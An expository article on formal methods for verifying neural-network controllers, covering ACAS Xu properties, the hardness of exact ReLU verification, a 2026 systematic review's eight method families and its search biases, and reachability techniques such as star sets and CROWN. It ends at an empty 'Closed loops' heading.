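# Eight families of formal methods for the safety of neural-network-based systems

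## What it means to prove that a system with a neural network is safe

Formal methods use logic and mathematics to prove that a computer system behaves as its designers require. The first systematic ones date from the late 1960s, and some industries now depend on them. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) reports that aircraft makers use them on flight software, under a certification standard that has allowed such proofs since the 2010s.

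Neural networks are a newer and harder target for formal methods because no programmer writes down what a network should do in each case. Training adjusts the network's numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples, but this doesn't establish how the network will respond to other inputs. If the network steers a car or an aircraft, someone has to show that those responses are safe too. In a February 2026 review, Newcomb and Ochoa sorted the techniques for doing this into eight families.

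### Networks and properties

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another, layer by layer. Each node in a layer multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed numbers (weights), adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, the activation function. Much verification research concentrates on the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). If V is the list of values in one layer, the next layer computes ReLU(W·V + b), where W holds the weights and b the biases. The output layer often leaves out the ReLU. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning its graph consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks. A kink can occur only where the sum entering some ReLU crosses zero.

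A network with one input and two hidden nodes is enough to show how most of the methods differ:

N(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between −1 and 1.

Both hidden nodes take x as input with weight 1. Their biases are 0 and −0.5, and the output node combines their outputs with weights 1 and −2.

A property is a precise statement of what the network must always, or never, do. For a network alone, *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) expresses the property as a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. Every input that meets the precondition must lead to an output that meets the postcondition. For the two-neuron network, the property is that N(x) ≤ 0.6 whenever x lies between −1 and 1. For image classifiers, the usual property is local robustness, which requires that every image within a small distance of a given one receive the same label.

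One of the field's most popular benchmarks is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first built it as a large lookup table from sensor measurements to turn advisories. The table needs more than 2 GB of memory, which is a concern for certified aircraft hardware, so engineers trained networks to imitate it in less than 3 MB. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the resulting 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Its five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system chooses the advisory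 with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks, φ1 to φ10. Property φ3 covers an intruder that is nearly dead ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and flying towards the aircraft, when the aircraft's speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's is at least 960. It requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score for any input in that region.

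### Proof and testing

A test runs the network on chosen inputs. The two-neuron network outputs 0 at −1, 0 and 1, which is below 0.6, but these tests don't establish its output at x = 0.3, and a finer grid of test points would still have gaps. Earlier certification work on ACAS Xu had used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient because the inputs vary continuously, so a fault can lie between any two tested inputs. A proof covers all the inputs in the precondition at once by reasoning about the network's formula instead of running the network on each input.

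A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs. It reports that the property holds, that it fails, or that the result is unknown. A report of failure should come with a counterexample, which is a concrete input (or, for a system that moves, a concrete run) that violates the property. Many tools search directly for a violation, so "unsatisfiable" means that no violating input exists and the property holds, the opposite of what a newcomer expects.

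A verifier is sound if it never declares a property true when it is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. Of the two, only soundness is indispensable. Urban and Miné treat it as a requirement of every formal method, and completeness is worth little without it. An observation in *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows why. The paper calls a verifier complete if it answers "true" for every true property. By that definition, an ordinary search for inputs that violate the property is complete if it reports "true" whenever it finds none, even though it will also report "true" for many false properties.

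Sound verifiers often work with an over-approximation, which is a set or a simpler model that contains every behaviour of the original and possibly more. If nothing in the over-approximation violates the property, nothing in the original does either. However, the over-approximation may contain a bad output that the network never produces, which causes a false alarm. The verifier can then only return "unknown" or try again with a tighter over-approximation.

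### The network, the closed loop and the running system

Two proofs about "the same" controller can have quite different objects.

The simplest object to verify is the network alone. A precondition and a postcondition fully specify what must be proved, and neither involves behavior over time. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares verifiers on this problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines each task as a network, a property and a time limit.

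A closed loop is a network together with the physical system it controls, in which the network's output changes the system's state and the new state becomes the network's next input. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), which covers a sister competition for such systems, writes the loop as ẋ(t) = f(x(t), u(x, t)), where x is the state of the physical system, u is the network's output, and f gives the rate at which the state changes. Because of this feedback, danger can build up over many steps even when each step looks sensible by itself.

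Proving a property of a neural network does not prove that the system using it is safe, as the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu shows. Katz and colleagues proved property φ3 for all 42 networks on which they tried it. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) then put the networks in a closed loop with a simple model of flight and made every assumption in the system's favour: perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each advisory at once, and an intruder that only flies straight. They worked backwards from the collision states to find permitted starting states that lead to them, and usually found one in under a minute. In one example, the aircraft is already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turns it back into that path.

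Bak and Tran also ran random simulations in batches of 1.5 million encounters. When the aircraft started at different heights and converged, a batch contained 0.07 collisions on average, so more than nine in ten batches had none. Someone who ran only one of these batches would most likely have been reassured that the system was safe.

The small example for closed loops is a robot that approaches a wall while a neural network chooses its actions. It has two versions.

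- In the discrete version the robot stands in cell 4, 3, 2 or 1, counted from the wall, and cell 0 is a collision. At each step it stands still or moves one cell towards the wall. A standing robot never slips. A moving robot slips one extra cell with probability 0.1, so a move from cell 4 ends in cell 3 with probability 0.9 and in cell 2 with probability 0.1.
- In the continuous version the gap between robot and wall is a distance in metres, the controller sets the robot's speed, and the gap must stay at least 0.5 m.

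"Must stay" is a statement about time, so a precondition and postcondition on one run of the network cannot express it. Temporal logic, a formal language that adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic, can. The robot's requirement becomes "always, gap ≥ 0.5", and a single moment with a smaller gap refutes it. A formula such as "eventually the robot is in cell 1" requires progress, and waiting never refutes it unless the formula sets a deadline. Engineers tend to want both kinds, because a robot that never moves is safe but makes no progress. The benchmarks of Sasaki and colleagues include both, with time limits. In one, a cart with a swinging weight must stay inside a given region for 20 seconds, and in a variant it must reach a target region within 5 seconds.

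The remaining object is the actual machine as it operates. A monitoring program that runs beside the controller can check each state or command as it occurs, and some monitors can also intervene. These checks apply to the run in progress, whereas the proofs described so far cover all possible runs in advance. Monitors can work without analyzing the network's internals, but one that predicts the next state still needs a model of how the machine moves.

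The running system also differs from the network that a verifier analyses. The mathematical network uses real numbers, but a computer rounds, and the result can depend on the order of operations. For example, in one standard number format, with rounding downwards, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can be sound for the real-number network and still fail to bound what the deployed one computes. This is a special case of a limit that Urban and Miné stress for model checking, which is that a guarantee about a model applies to the machine only as far as the model is faithful.

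### Why exact proofs are expensive

A ReLU is either on, when it passes a positive number through, or off, when it outputs zero. If the state of every ReLU in a network is fixed, the network computes a linear function on some region of the inputs. Checking a linear property on that region is a linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve quickly. But a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, each with its own region to check. That is at most four for the two-neuron network and up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, for one ACAS Xu network.

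Katz and colleagues argued that no fast method is likely to work for every network, because deciding whether some permitted input leads to a forbidden output is NP-complete. NP-complete problems are all equally hard in the worst case, and nobody knows a fast general algorithm for any of them. Their argument translates one such problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has the form "a or b or c". If true is written as 1 and false as 0, one ReLU can evaluate a clause, because 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + c)) is 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 if none is. (A negated variable enters as 1 − a.) The output node adds up the clause values. The sum can equal the number of clauses only if some assignment satisfies them all, so a verifier that was fast for every network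 could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repaired flaws in the published proof. A network's inputs are real numbers, so an input can be 0.5, which is neither true nor false. Katz and colleagues had added a small sub-network for each input to exclude such values, but it accepts every number between 0 and 1. The replacement uses two ReLUs to compute |x − 0.5| − 0.5, which is zero only at 0 and 1.

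Sälzer and Lange also replaced the argument that the problem is in NP, meaning that a "yes" answer has a short certificate. Their certificate lists which ReLUs are on, and a linear program uses that list to recover a violating input. The difficulty therefore comes from the number of ReLUs, and the problem can be solved in polynomial time if that number is capped at a constant. Few other restrictions help, since the problem stays NP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output. The extended version of the paper, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), shows the same for networks that use only ReLU activations.

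All this concerns the search for a violation. Proving that there is none is the complementary problem, which is coNP-complete. The difference matters in practice because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but no known type of safety certificate stays short for every safe network.

Exact verification of ReLU networks can be hard even when their weights are not finely tuned. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, considered networks with random noise added to every weight and bias. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no sound and complete verifier has polynomial expected running time on the noisy versions of every network. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that for several related questions, such as whether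 a network's output is ever positive, plain enumeration is essentially optimal under another standard assumption. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Both results concern the worst case. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify, and Katz and colleagues found that their verifier could ignore many of the ReLUs in the ACAS Xu networks.

Closed loops are harder to verify. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) studies whether a network that receives its own output as its next input ever enters a given region. Even with only four nodes per layer, this question is NP-complete if the number of steps is comparable to the size of the problem's description. If the description gives the number of steps in binary, a short description can stand for an enormous number, and the question becomes NEXP-complete, which puts it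 provably beyond any polynomial-time algorithm. With no limit on the steps, it is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

So every method gives something up. According to Urban and Miné, a sound tool for checking software in general must sacrifice full automation, generality or completeness. Methods for neural networks mostly give up speed, precision or generality. A complete verifier stays precise but may run for an exponentially long time. An incomplete verifier replaces the kinked ReLU functions with simpler over-approximations, so it can handle larger networks but sometimes answers "unknown". Other methods narrow the question, for example to a limited number of steps or to a model with finitely many states. The robot in its cells is such a finite model, with five states where the real robot has a continuum. A proof about the cells applies to the real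 robot only if the cells and the slip probability describe it well.

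## Where the eight families come from

The eight families come from a systematic literature review, a survey with documented search terms and selection rules so that others can repeat the search. The review, *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026), addresses three questions: (1) which formal methods researchers use to make machine-learning systems safe, and how these methods improve on testing; (2) in which applications they have succeeded; and (3) what gaps remain, and what future research these gaps suggest. The eight families answer the first part of question 1, which methods researchers use.

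The review defines formal verification broadly, as any rigorous mathematical method that reasons logically about a system's behaviour and gives theoretical guarantees for stated properties. This includes a proof that the two-neuron network's output never exceeds 0.6. In practice, it also includes a statistical bound computed from simulated runs, which a stricter definition might exclude.

### The search

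Newcomb and Ochoa searched four digital libraries: IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library, Elsevier's ScienceDirect and Springer. Their search string joined five groups of terms with AND, so a paper had to contain at least one term from every group:

- a kind of machine learning, such as "neural network", "reinforcement learning" (training by trial and reward) or "large language model";
- a formal method, from a list of eight terms: "formal methods", "formal verification", "temporal logic", "model checking", "theorem proving", "runtime verification", "reactive synthesis" and "automated reasoning";
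- "testing" or "traditional verification";
- "safety", "safe" or "quality";
- a critical setting, such as "safety-critical" or "mission-critical".

The groups follow a standard template for review questions, PICOC, which stands for population, intervention, comparison, outcome and context. The search string includes "testing" because the review compares formal methods with testing.

Newcomb and Ochoa adjusted their search for two of the libraries. ScienceDirect limits the number of connectors in a query, so they split the string into two shorter ones. Springer returned 705 papers, which they cut to 135 by requiring the title to contain "formal", "temporal logic", "verification", "model checking" or "runtime".

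The four libraries then returned 916 papers in total. Newcomb and Ochoa read the titles and abstracts and kept English-language papers from 2020 to June 2025 that reported original empirical research in a journal, conference or workshop. They dropped papers on cybersecurity and on autonomous systems in general. They also dropped papers that verify a controller or code written by a machine-learning model, because those papers do not verify the model itself. Finally, they removed any paper that did not explicitly mention "formal verification" or "formal methods".

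This left 46 studies: 22 from Springer, 11 from IEEE Xplore, 8 from the ACM library and 5 from ScienceDirect. Newcomb and Ochoa call the yearly output steady, but the counts vary too much to show a trend, with 16 studies from 2023, 5 from 2024 and 8 from the first half of 2025.

### Grouping the 46 studies

Newcomb and Ochoa filled in a data form for each study and then grouped the findings into eight families, rather than choosing the families in advance. The search string supports this, since only two of its eight formal-methods terms, model checking and runtime verification, became the names of families. When a study fitted several families, they placed it in the one they judged most applicable.

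The numbers in the table show how many studies Newcomb and Ochoa describe under each heading. SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories, which is logic extended with arithmetic.

| Family | The review's definition, in brief | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability and over-approximation | Compute the set of all outputs that a bounded set of inputs can produce, exactly or as an over-approximation | 12 |
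| SMT and abstraction refinement | Write the network and the property as logical formulas and let a solver look for a violation, often on a smaller over-approximating model first | 11 |
| Integer programming | Write the network and the property as linear constraints, with integer variables for discrete choices such as a ReLU being on or off | 4 |
| Model checking | Build a model of the system's states and explore it systematically for violations | 9 |
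| Runtime verification | Generate a monitor from a formal specification and check the system as it runs | 7 |
| Shielding | Check each action a learning agent chooses and correct the unsafe ones | 1 |
| Control barrier functions | Score the safety of each state, and require that every safe state has an action that keeps the system safe | 1 |
| Risk verification | Use recorded runs to bound, with high confidence, how bad the worst runs are | 1 |

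A classification made this way depends on which papers its authors happened to collect. A different set of 46 papers might well have produced six or ten families. A single study could form a family if it looked different from the rest, and three of the eight families contain only one study each. One of these, "risk verification", takes its name from the title of its study, *Risk verification of stochastic systems with neural network controllers* by Cleaveland and colleagues (2022).

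The grouping also rests largely on one person's reading. According to the review's statement of contributions, Newcomb did the data curation, investigation and analysis, and Ochoa supervised. The review reports no measure of agreement between independent readers. Another reader could have set some of the boundaries between families differently, though this is no reason to distrust the families.

### How the search shaped the counts

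The search doesn't show how research is distributed across the families, so the table is not evidence that reachability is twelve times as active as shielding.

Newcomb and Ochoa's search required every paper to mention testing or traditional verification, and they list this requirement among the limitations of their review. Arber, Wood and Miller, in *Search strategy development*, a guide for reviews in health research, explain that a search misses any paper with no term from one of the required groups. They report that searchers usually avoid requiring every element of a PICO template (PICOC without the context), because titles and abstracts often describe some elements poorly or omit them. Comparisons and outcomes are worse search terms than populations and interventions. Newcomb and Ochoa required all five elements of their template. It is hard to say how many relevant papers the testing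 requirement excluded, because the review doesn't specify whether the libraries searched full texts or only abstracts. A full-text search may have missed few, since many machine-learning papers mention "testing" somewhere.

The title filter at Springer probably did more to skew the mix, because papers on reachability and SMT solving tend to have "verification" in the title. Those two families account for 16 of the 22 Springer studies, and shielding, control barrier functions and risk verification account for none. In total, the filter may not have lost many relevant papers. The 22 studies are 3.1% of Springer's original 705 results, the same share as in the other three libraries (24 of 781), and Arber and colleagues cite about 3% as typical for health reviews. But one might have expected a higher share from Springer, because it publishes the proceedings of many formal-methods conferences.

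Titles of shielding papers show why. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites at least ten other works with "shield" or "shielding" in the title, such as "Safe reinforcement learning via shielding" and "Robust shielding for safe reinforcement learning". None of the ten titles contains any of the five terms that the Springer filter required, so if Springer had published these works, the filter would have removed them all before anybody read an abstract. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 Springer paper on TEMPEST, a tool that constructs shields, and that paper's title has none of the five terms either. One Springer paper with "shielded" in its title reached the final 46, but the title also contains "model checking", and Newcomb and Ochoa classed the study under model checking.

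The choice of libraries excluded more papers. Newcomb and Ochoa left out preprints, where much machine-learning research first appears, and they acknowledge that they did not review work in other libraries. Several of the largest machine-learning and AI conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI, publish their proceedings elsewhere; ICML papers, for instance, appear in *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research*. Researchers who train agents to act safely have good reason to publish at these conferences, while those who build SMT-based verifiers may prefer a formal-methods conference whose proceedings Springer publishes.

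The review lacks some shielding research even from the four libraries. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) cites "Adaptive shielding via parametric safety proofs", which Feng, Zhu and colleagues published in an ACM journal in 2025. The 2025 paper is not among the review's 46. The search terms, the June cut-off or the screening could explain its absence.

The mismatch is even larger for control barrier functions. The review includes only one study from this field, yet several surveys cover the field's work on learning. They include *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), which cites at least two more. Some of the mismatch is justified, because many barrier-function papers involve no machine learning and so fall outside the review's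 subject. But the field grew out of control theory, and its vocabulary differs from that of program verification. *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026) cites works on cars, walking robots, battery charging and other applications, and their titles refer to "safe" or "safety-critical" control. The review's last rule would exclude a paper that proves a robot never leaves its safe region if the paper doesn't use the phrase "formal methods".

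So the counts measure how many papers in four libraries use the language of formal verification and also match the other search terms. They may be a fair sample for reachability and SMT solving, where papers usually use that language. For shielding and control barrier functions, they are far too low to indicate how active the fields are. The search found only one paper on risk verification, which is too few to judge by.

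### The quality of the studies

Newcomb and Ochoa scored each study on nine questions, including whether it states its aims, defines its methods, could be replicated and discusses its limitations. Each answer earned 0, 0.5 or 1 point. They used the scores to describe the studies and excluded none for a low score. They gave two reasons: they were mainly interested in ideas, and they considered the field too small for further cuts.

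Most studies scored well. The totals range from 3.5 to 9, and the most common is 8, which 15 studies received. The studies were weakest at discussing their limitations. Only seven of the 46 explicitly discuss limitations, challenges or threats to validity, six more do so in part, and the other 33 received no credit on this question. It is one of nine questions, so a study can ignore it and still score 8.

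This omission matters more for safety research than its weight in the score suggests, because readers would expect to learn from the limitations section which of a proof's assumptions might fail in practice.

### The gaps the review found

The main gap is scale. According to Newcomb and Ochoa, the studies concentrate on small and medium-sized networks and often don't quantify how running time grows with problem size. Many evaluations use small benchmarks from a single domain, with no real-world validation. One of the exceptions is a runtime-verification study by Cofer and colleagues (2022), which reports a flight test of a neural network for collision avoidance.

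Newcomb and Ochoa also call for common benchmarks and metrics so that researchers can compare tools fairly. Their selection of papers seems to have influenced this conclusion. The VNN-COMP competition had been comparing verifiers on shared benchmarks since 2020, the first year the review covers. The need is more plausible for monitors, shields and other methods that the competition doesn't cover.

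The review also found that nearly all the studies apply formal methods only after training. If a verifier then finds a fault, the engineers have to retrain the network and start the proof again, and the review recommends building formal checks into training. It names two exceptions. El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León (2021) verify an abstract model of several learning agents, and Hunt and colleagues (2021) replace an agent's unsafe actions with safe ones. The review's own summaries suggest at least two more, both by Adelt and colleagues: a 2021 study in which monitors check an agent's actions during training, and the 2023 study of shielded learning that came in through the Springer filter.

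This gap is probably also narrower in the field than in the sample. A shield, by the review's definition, works alongside a learning agent, so a search that found more shielding papers would likely have found more safety checks during training.

The remaining complaints are about adoption. Combining formal methods with advanced machine learning takes expertise in both, and few of the studies discuss how their tools would fit into the software that engineers already use to build networks, such as PyTorch and TensorFlow.

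Almost none of the studies cover large language models, although the search string included them. The only study of a chatbot, by Ferrando and colleagues (2023), uses a monitor to check that a conversation follows a prescribed protocol. The monitor relies on a separate component that turns each user message into structured data. A chatbot that works directly from text to text may have no such component, and Newcomb and Ochoa list verifying such systems as an open problem.

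## Reachability: computing every output the system can produce

Reachability analysis passes the whole set of permitted inputs, rather than a single input, through the network layer by layer to compute a set containing every output the network can produce. The verifier then compares this output set with the forbidden region. For the two-neuron network, the input set is the interval from −1 to 1, and the forbidden region is everything above 0.6.

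If the output set doesn't overlap the set of unsafe outputs, the property holds. If they overlap and the output set is exact, the property fails, and the verifier can trace the overlap back to the inputs that cause it. If the output set is an over-approximation, the overlap may be a false alarm.

A layer's weights and biases only stretch, turn and shift the set, which is easy to compute, but the ReLUs are harder. Suppose a ReLU's input z lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU is always on, and if u is at most 0, it is always off. If l is negative and u is positive, the ReLU is unstable and bends the set at z = 0. The verifier must then either split the set there or cover the bent set with a simpler one.

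### Intervals, zonotopes and star sets

The simplest representation stores one interval for each node. In the two-neuron network, the sum entering the first hidden node lies between −1 and 1, so the node's output lies between 0 and 1. The sum entering the second lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so its output lies between 0 and 0.5. The network subtracts twice the second output from the first, so the network's output lies between 0 − 2·0.5 = −1 and 1 − 2·0 = 1.

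The true range is 0 to 0.5. The interval bound is loose because separate intervals don't capture the fact that both nodes depend on the same x. The first node outputs 1 only at x = 1, while the second outputs 0 only when x is at most 0.5, so no input produces both.

A zonotope records how values depend on each other. It consists of all points c + a₁v₁ + … + aₘvₘ, where c is the centre, the vectors v₁ to vₘ are the generators, and each coefficient aᵢ varies freely between −1 and 1. With x = a₁, the sums entering the two hidden nodes are a₁ and a₁ − 0.5, so they always change by the same amount. *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran and Xiang, 2020) reports that AI2, a verifier based on zonotopes, can handle networks of up to 50,000 neurons.

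Zonotopes are symmetric about their centre, so cutting one in half usually leaves something that isn't a zonotope. Star sets don't have this problem. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) defines a star set with the same formula as a zonotope, except that the coefficients must satisfy linear inequalities, P·a ≤ q, instead of ranging freely from −1 to 1. Any bounded convex polyhedron can take this form.

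*Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability* (Tran, Choi and colleagues, 2023) shows that star sets suit ReLU networks because the two operations a layer needs take little computation. The verifier applies weights W and biases b by replacing the centre c with W·c + b and each generator v with W·v, and leaves the inequalities unchanged. It splits the set at z = 0 by adding one inequality to each half.

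Cutting at every unstable ReLU gives an exact result. For the two-neuron network it produces three pieces:

- For x below 0, both ReLUs are off and the output is 0.
- For x from 0 to 0.5, only the first is on and the output is x.
- For x from 0.5 to 1, both are on and the output is x − 2(x − 0.5) = 1 − x.

The largest output across all pieces is 0.5, which proves that N(x) ≤ 0.6. In a larger network, each unstable ReLU can double the number of pieces.

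### Covering an unstable ReLU

A verifier can avoid this growth by keeping a single set that covers the bent part. The usual methods differ in the bounds they place on y = ReLU(z). In the table, λ = u/(u − l) is the slope of the line from (l, 0) to (u, u).

| Method | Bounds on an unstable ReLU | Upper bound for the two-neuron network |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 ≤ y ≤ u | 1 |
| Zonotope | λz ≤ y ≤ λ(z − l) | 0.75 |
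| Triangle (used with star sets) | y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ λ(z − l) | 0.75 |
| CROWN, with a fixed lower slope | αz ≤ y ≤ λ(z − l), α either 0 or 1 | 1 |
| CROWN, with the best lower slope | αz ≤ y ≤ λ(z − l), α between 0 and 1 | 0.75 |

The triangle relaxation is named for the shape its three inequalities enclose. For the first hidden node, l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper inequality is ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2. The second node's output is at least 0 and at least x − 0.5. The network's output is therefore at most (x + 1)/2 − 2·max(0, x − 0.5), which reaches its maximum of 0.75 at x = 0.5. This is tighter than the interval bound but still too high to prove N(x) ≤ 0.6. The error comes from the first node, which outputs 0.5 at x = 0.5, although the triangle allows values up to 0.75.

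The zonotope's parallelogram has twice the area of the triangle, although the two give the same bound on this network. The triangle takes more computation because it requires l and u for each node, and finding their best values means solving two linear programs per node. Tran and colleagues therefore use a relaxation factor, which sets how many nodes use quick estimates of l and u instead of linear programs. Looser estimates make the triangle larger, but the method stays sound.

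CROWN avoids linear programs altogether. It starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each ReLU by a straight line. If a node raises the output, CROWN uses the line above the ReLU. If it lowers the output, CROWN uses the line below. Once only the inputs remain, the maximum is easy to read off. For the two-neuron network this gives

N(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2α(x − 0.5).

The original CROWN sets the lower slope α to 1 if u is at least −l, and to 0 otherwise. Here u is 0.5 and l is −1.5, so α is 0 and the bound is (x + 1)/2, which reaches 1. A later version, α-CROWN, searches for the best slope. At α = 0.25 the x terms cancel, leaving a bound of 0.75, the same as with the triangle. These calculations are mostly matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly, and the complete verifier α,β-CROWN builds on them.

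The triangle is the tightest convex cover of a single ReLU, so no convex method that treats the ReLUs separately can get below 0.75 here without splitting. A convex method that covers both ReLUs together can reach 0.5. The review by Tang, Zheng and Liu (2023) includes a study of a tool that takes this approach, grouping neurons and relaxing each group jointly. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Khalife, Farhood and Garoche, 2026) uses curved bounds instead. It generates quadratic inequalities from sample points of an activation function, then proves that each inequality holds for the whole function. Adding more inequalities can tighten the set, but the later analysis then takes more computation.

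The simplest remedy is to split the input set. For x between −1 and 0, both ReLUs in the two-neuron network are off. For x between 0 and 1, only the second is unstable, and the triangle relaxation gives exactly 0.5. One split at x = 0 therefore proves the property. But the number of boxes grows quickly with the number of inputs. Halving the range of each of ten inputs gives 1,024 boxes.

How much a tighter method helps depends on the time available, as results on the ACAS Xu networks show. Tumlin and colleagues tried several methods on 20 instances of property φ3. Interval bounds from a MathWorks library took 0.06 seconds on average and proved none. Star sets with the triangle relaxation took 0.69 seconds and proved ten. Exact star sets proved only eight, because nine instances hit the 15-minute limit. The others took about a minute on average. All three methods also found three violations,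 which presumably come from the three networks on which Katz and colleagues had not tried φ3.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network processes a sequence, such as speech or sensor readings, and carries a hidden state from each time step to the next. The new state is ReLU(W·h + U·x + b), where h is the previous state, x is the current input, and W, U and b are fixed. One way to verify such a network is to unroll it, copying the recurrent layer for every time step and treating the result as one deep network, but this network soon becomes too large as the sequence gets longer.

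The review's study of recurrent networks, by Choi and colleagues (2025), extends star sets to these networks. Newcomb and Ochoa describe the method as unrolling the layers incrementally, but the 2023 conference version, by Tran and colleagues, presents it as a way to avoid unrolling. At each step, the method adds two star sets, one for the previous states and one for the new inputs. The sum is also a star set, with the generators and inequalities of both.

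Tran and colleagues tested the method on networks that recognise speakers. For each of 25 input sequences, they checked whether a change of up to 0.01 in each input value could alter the answer. On a small network with 20-step sequences, their exact method was about ten times as fast as an earlier exact tool based on unrolling. But the computation needed varied greatly between inputs. Several sequences needed just one star set and a few hundredths of a second. The worst needed 3 star sets after 5 steps, 34 after 10, 377 after 15 and 4,181 after 20, and its 20-step analysis took more than six minutes.

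Another tool, RnnVerify, had reported the small network robust for all 25 sequences, but Tran and colleagues' exact method found counterexamples for 12 of them at 20 steps. RnnVerify still reported robustness when they raised the permitted change from 0.01 to 1. If the counterexamples are right, the tool or the way it was used was unsound, so its speed and number of "proofs" are not evidence of quality.

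On larger networks, Tran and colleagues used the triangle relaxation. For one network with two recurrent layers of four units each, it proved 21 of 25 cases at 20 steps but took 509 seconds on average. Using quick estimates for every node cut the time to 0.43 seconds but reduced the number of proofs to 12. A user who needs an answer in real time may accept fewer proofs, but someone certifying a product can probably wait for the slower method.

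*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses hybrid zonotopes instead of star sets. Some coefficients in a hybrid zonotope can take only the values −1 and 1, so one hybrid zonotope can represent many separate pieces.

### Uncertain weights, images and other kinds of data

A network's weights can be uncertain as well as its inputs, because engineers often round them to save memory and hardware faults can change them. A study in the review by Meyer (2023) computes an interval for each output when every input, weight and bias lies in a known range. According to Newcomb and Ochoa, the method first bounds the slope of each output with respect to each uncertain quantity. If the slope is always positive, the largest output occurs at the top of that quantity's range, so the method only needs to evaluate suitably chosen combinations of range endpoints.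 It repeats this for every block of consecutive layers and keeps the overlap of the resulting intervals, which is sound because each interval contains the true values. The method works for any activation function whose slope is bounded.

Interval bounds can be loose for weight errors too. NNV3, the newest version of a star-set tool, includes ModelStar, a representation whose generators stand for changes to the weights. Tumlin and colleagues tested it on 100 images of handwritten digits, allowing errors in one layer's weights about as large as those from rounding to 8 bits. ModelStar proved that 69 images kept their correct label, while an earlier method based on interval bounds proved this for 13. The comparison covers errors in only one layer at a time. Errors in several layers, or in a wide one, add many generators and slow the analysis considerably.

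Images are difficult mainly because of their size. In semantic segmentation, a network labels every pixel, for example as road or pedestrian, so the verifier must bound the scores of every pixel. A 2021 study in the review, by Tran, Pal and colleagues, uses ImageStars, which are star sets whose centre and generators are images, and a relaxation factor to reduce the number of linear programs. Another study in the review, by Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), reduces the input size by learning a compact description of the camera images, and verifies the controller over that description. The proof covers only images that the description can represent, so an unusual scene may fall outside it.

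*Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (2023), another study in the review, deals with time series. It represents bounded sensor noise as a star set and compares the network's output range with the permitted range at each time step.

NNV3 extends star sets to several further kinds of network and property:

- VolumeStar covers video and three-dimensional medical scans. On four-frame videos of digits, it proved robustness for seven of ten samples at each of three noise levels, in about 37 seconds per sample.
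- GraphStar covers graph neural networks, which operate on connected data such as a power grid. Tumlin and colleagues demonstrated it on a standard grid model with 24 nodes.
- FairNNV checks fairness. For 87–89% of the people tested in a census data set, it proved that changing a sensitive attribute alone would not change the network's prediction. When the other attributes could also vary, by up to 0.1, it certified only 22–27%.

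For networks too large for these methods, NNV3 offers a probabilistic mode. It trains a simpler model to imitate the network, measures the imitation's error on thousands of random inputs, and enlarges the output set to account for that error. On a small object detector, it established three properties in about two minutes each, with 99.9% confidence that at least 99.9% of new inputs from the same distribution have outputs inside the set. This is much weaker than a sound proof because the set may omit some outputs, and an attacker who searches for rare inputs may find the ones that produce them.

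Tumlin and colleagues describe their experiments as feasibility demonstrations, and the samples are small. NNV3 also doesn't yet handle attention, the central mechanism in large language models.

### Closed loops

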